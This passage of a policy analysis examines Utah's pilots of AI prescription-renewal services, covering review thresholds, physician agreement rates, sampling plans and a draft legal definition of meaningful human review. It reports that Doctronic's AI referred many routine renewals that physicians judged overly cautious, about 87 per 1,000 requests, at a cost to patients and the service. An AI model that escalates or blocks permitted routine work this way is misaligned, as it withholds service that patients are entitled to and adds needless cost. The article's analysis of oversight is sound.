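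The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy later tightened the first phase. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, physicians must now review 250 prescriptions in each group of medications before that group can advance. The change makes sense because the service covered 191 drugs, so the original 250 patients would have provided little more than one case per drug on average. Two of those drugs are the anticoagulants apixaban and rivaroxaban, and a good record with allergy tablets wouldn't show whether the service handles them safely. Even 250 renewals in one group without a serious error would be compatible with a true serious-error rate of about 1.2%.

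A second company, Legion, renews psychiatric drugs under stricter numerical conditions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires physicians to agree with more than 98% of Legion's first 250 decisions and more than 99% of the next 1,000. That allows at most four disagreements in the first phase and nine in the second. Legion would also meet this condition if an inattentive physician approved everything. The pharmacy technicians' accuracy test has the same weakness.

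### What the first five months showed

Doctronic's early results, reported in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, would not have met Legion's standard. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians, who worked for Doctronic, agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results. Recommending renewal without that information is the same kind of fault as giving an enoxaparin dose without asking for a creatinine level.

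A second physician then reviewed the disputed cases, and must have agreed with the AI in about two-thirds of them, because at least one of the two physicians approved 97% of all recommended renewals. A second review limited to disputed cases can only raise the approval rate. Doctronic would also have to give second physicians some undisputed renewals to find cases where the AI and the first physician overlooked the same missing test.

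*Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for its medical board, reports that clinicians agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. This is reassuring about ordinary cases, but as with HealthBench, it doesn't show who is right. *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an update the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote about three months after the launch, had more direct evidence of safety. Nobody had reported a serious incident, and Doctronic had rated the risk in disputed cases as minor to moderate at most. The state has since arranged for a third party to validate the company's data.

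The AI referred the remaining 28% of requests to a physician, who considered 31% of these referrals overly cautious. That is about 87 unnecessary referrals per 1,000 requests. Medical Economics (2026) reports that patients the AI doesn't clear can have a free video visit, for which Doctronic normally charges $39. At that price, the unnecessary referrals would cost about $3,400, while 1,000 renewals at the company's $4 fee bring in $4,000. The fee is also supposed to pay for identity checks and medical records.

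Doctronic can adjust the system to refer fewer patients, and might want to, given these figures. In its published data sheet, the office told TechTarget's readers that it was in no hurry for this to happen. It has good reason to wait, because while physicians review every case, they can see whether a less cautious setting also lets more bad renewals through. Once they review only a sample, an increase in bad renewals could take months to show up.

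In July, ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that physicians were still reviewing every renewal and that Doctronic expected to move to automatic renewals soon. Fierce Healthcare says Doctronic will then check 10% of cases, although the original agreement required physicians to review all of the next 1,000 cases. A 10% sample would take ten times as many patients to reveal the same number of errors. In the spring, eleven members of the state's medical licensing board had asked for the trial to stop, citing side effects and drug interactions.

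### When review counts as review

Utah may soon define in law what a human reviewer has to do. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) summarises a draft that the state published on November 24. The draft defines meaningful review as a licensed clinician evaluating the specific output for the specific patient before it reaches that patient, with the power to change or reject it. Checking only a sample or checking afterwards doesn't count, nor does review by a clinician who is too overloaded, rushed or poorly informed to assess each output properly.

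By this definition, the two cheapest expert arrangements in the budget would leave most answers without meaningful review, because no expert reads them before the patient does. The draft would still allow such systems, but only under a temporary, supervised agreement like Doctronic's. It would also rule out having one pharmacist review 1,000 answers in an afternoon to save money.

Courts could add to the cost of a missed error. Nonalgorithmic describes an experiment in which 652 adults considered a malpractice case against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. Without AI, 56% sided with the patient, compared with 73% when an AI had flagged the bleed. The share was 49% when participants learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms. In a second study, about 75% sided against a radiologist who had read the scan only after seeing the AI's flag, compared with 53% when the radiologist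 had also read it beforehand. Having the reviewer judge before seeing the tool's output takes longer, but these results suggest that it may offer some legal protection as well as a record of the reviewer's own opinion.

The US 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises health professionals from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that the professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations instead of relying mainly on the software. A dosing tool that shows a pharmacist the patient's kidney clearance and the drug label's table of doses by kidney function comes much closer to meeting that condition than one that shows only "approved".

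The exemption is for software used by professionals, but Doctronic deals directly with patients. Some experts told ABC News that the service does things the FDA is supposed to oversee. The agency has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). For now, that leaves Utah to decide how much human review the service needs.
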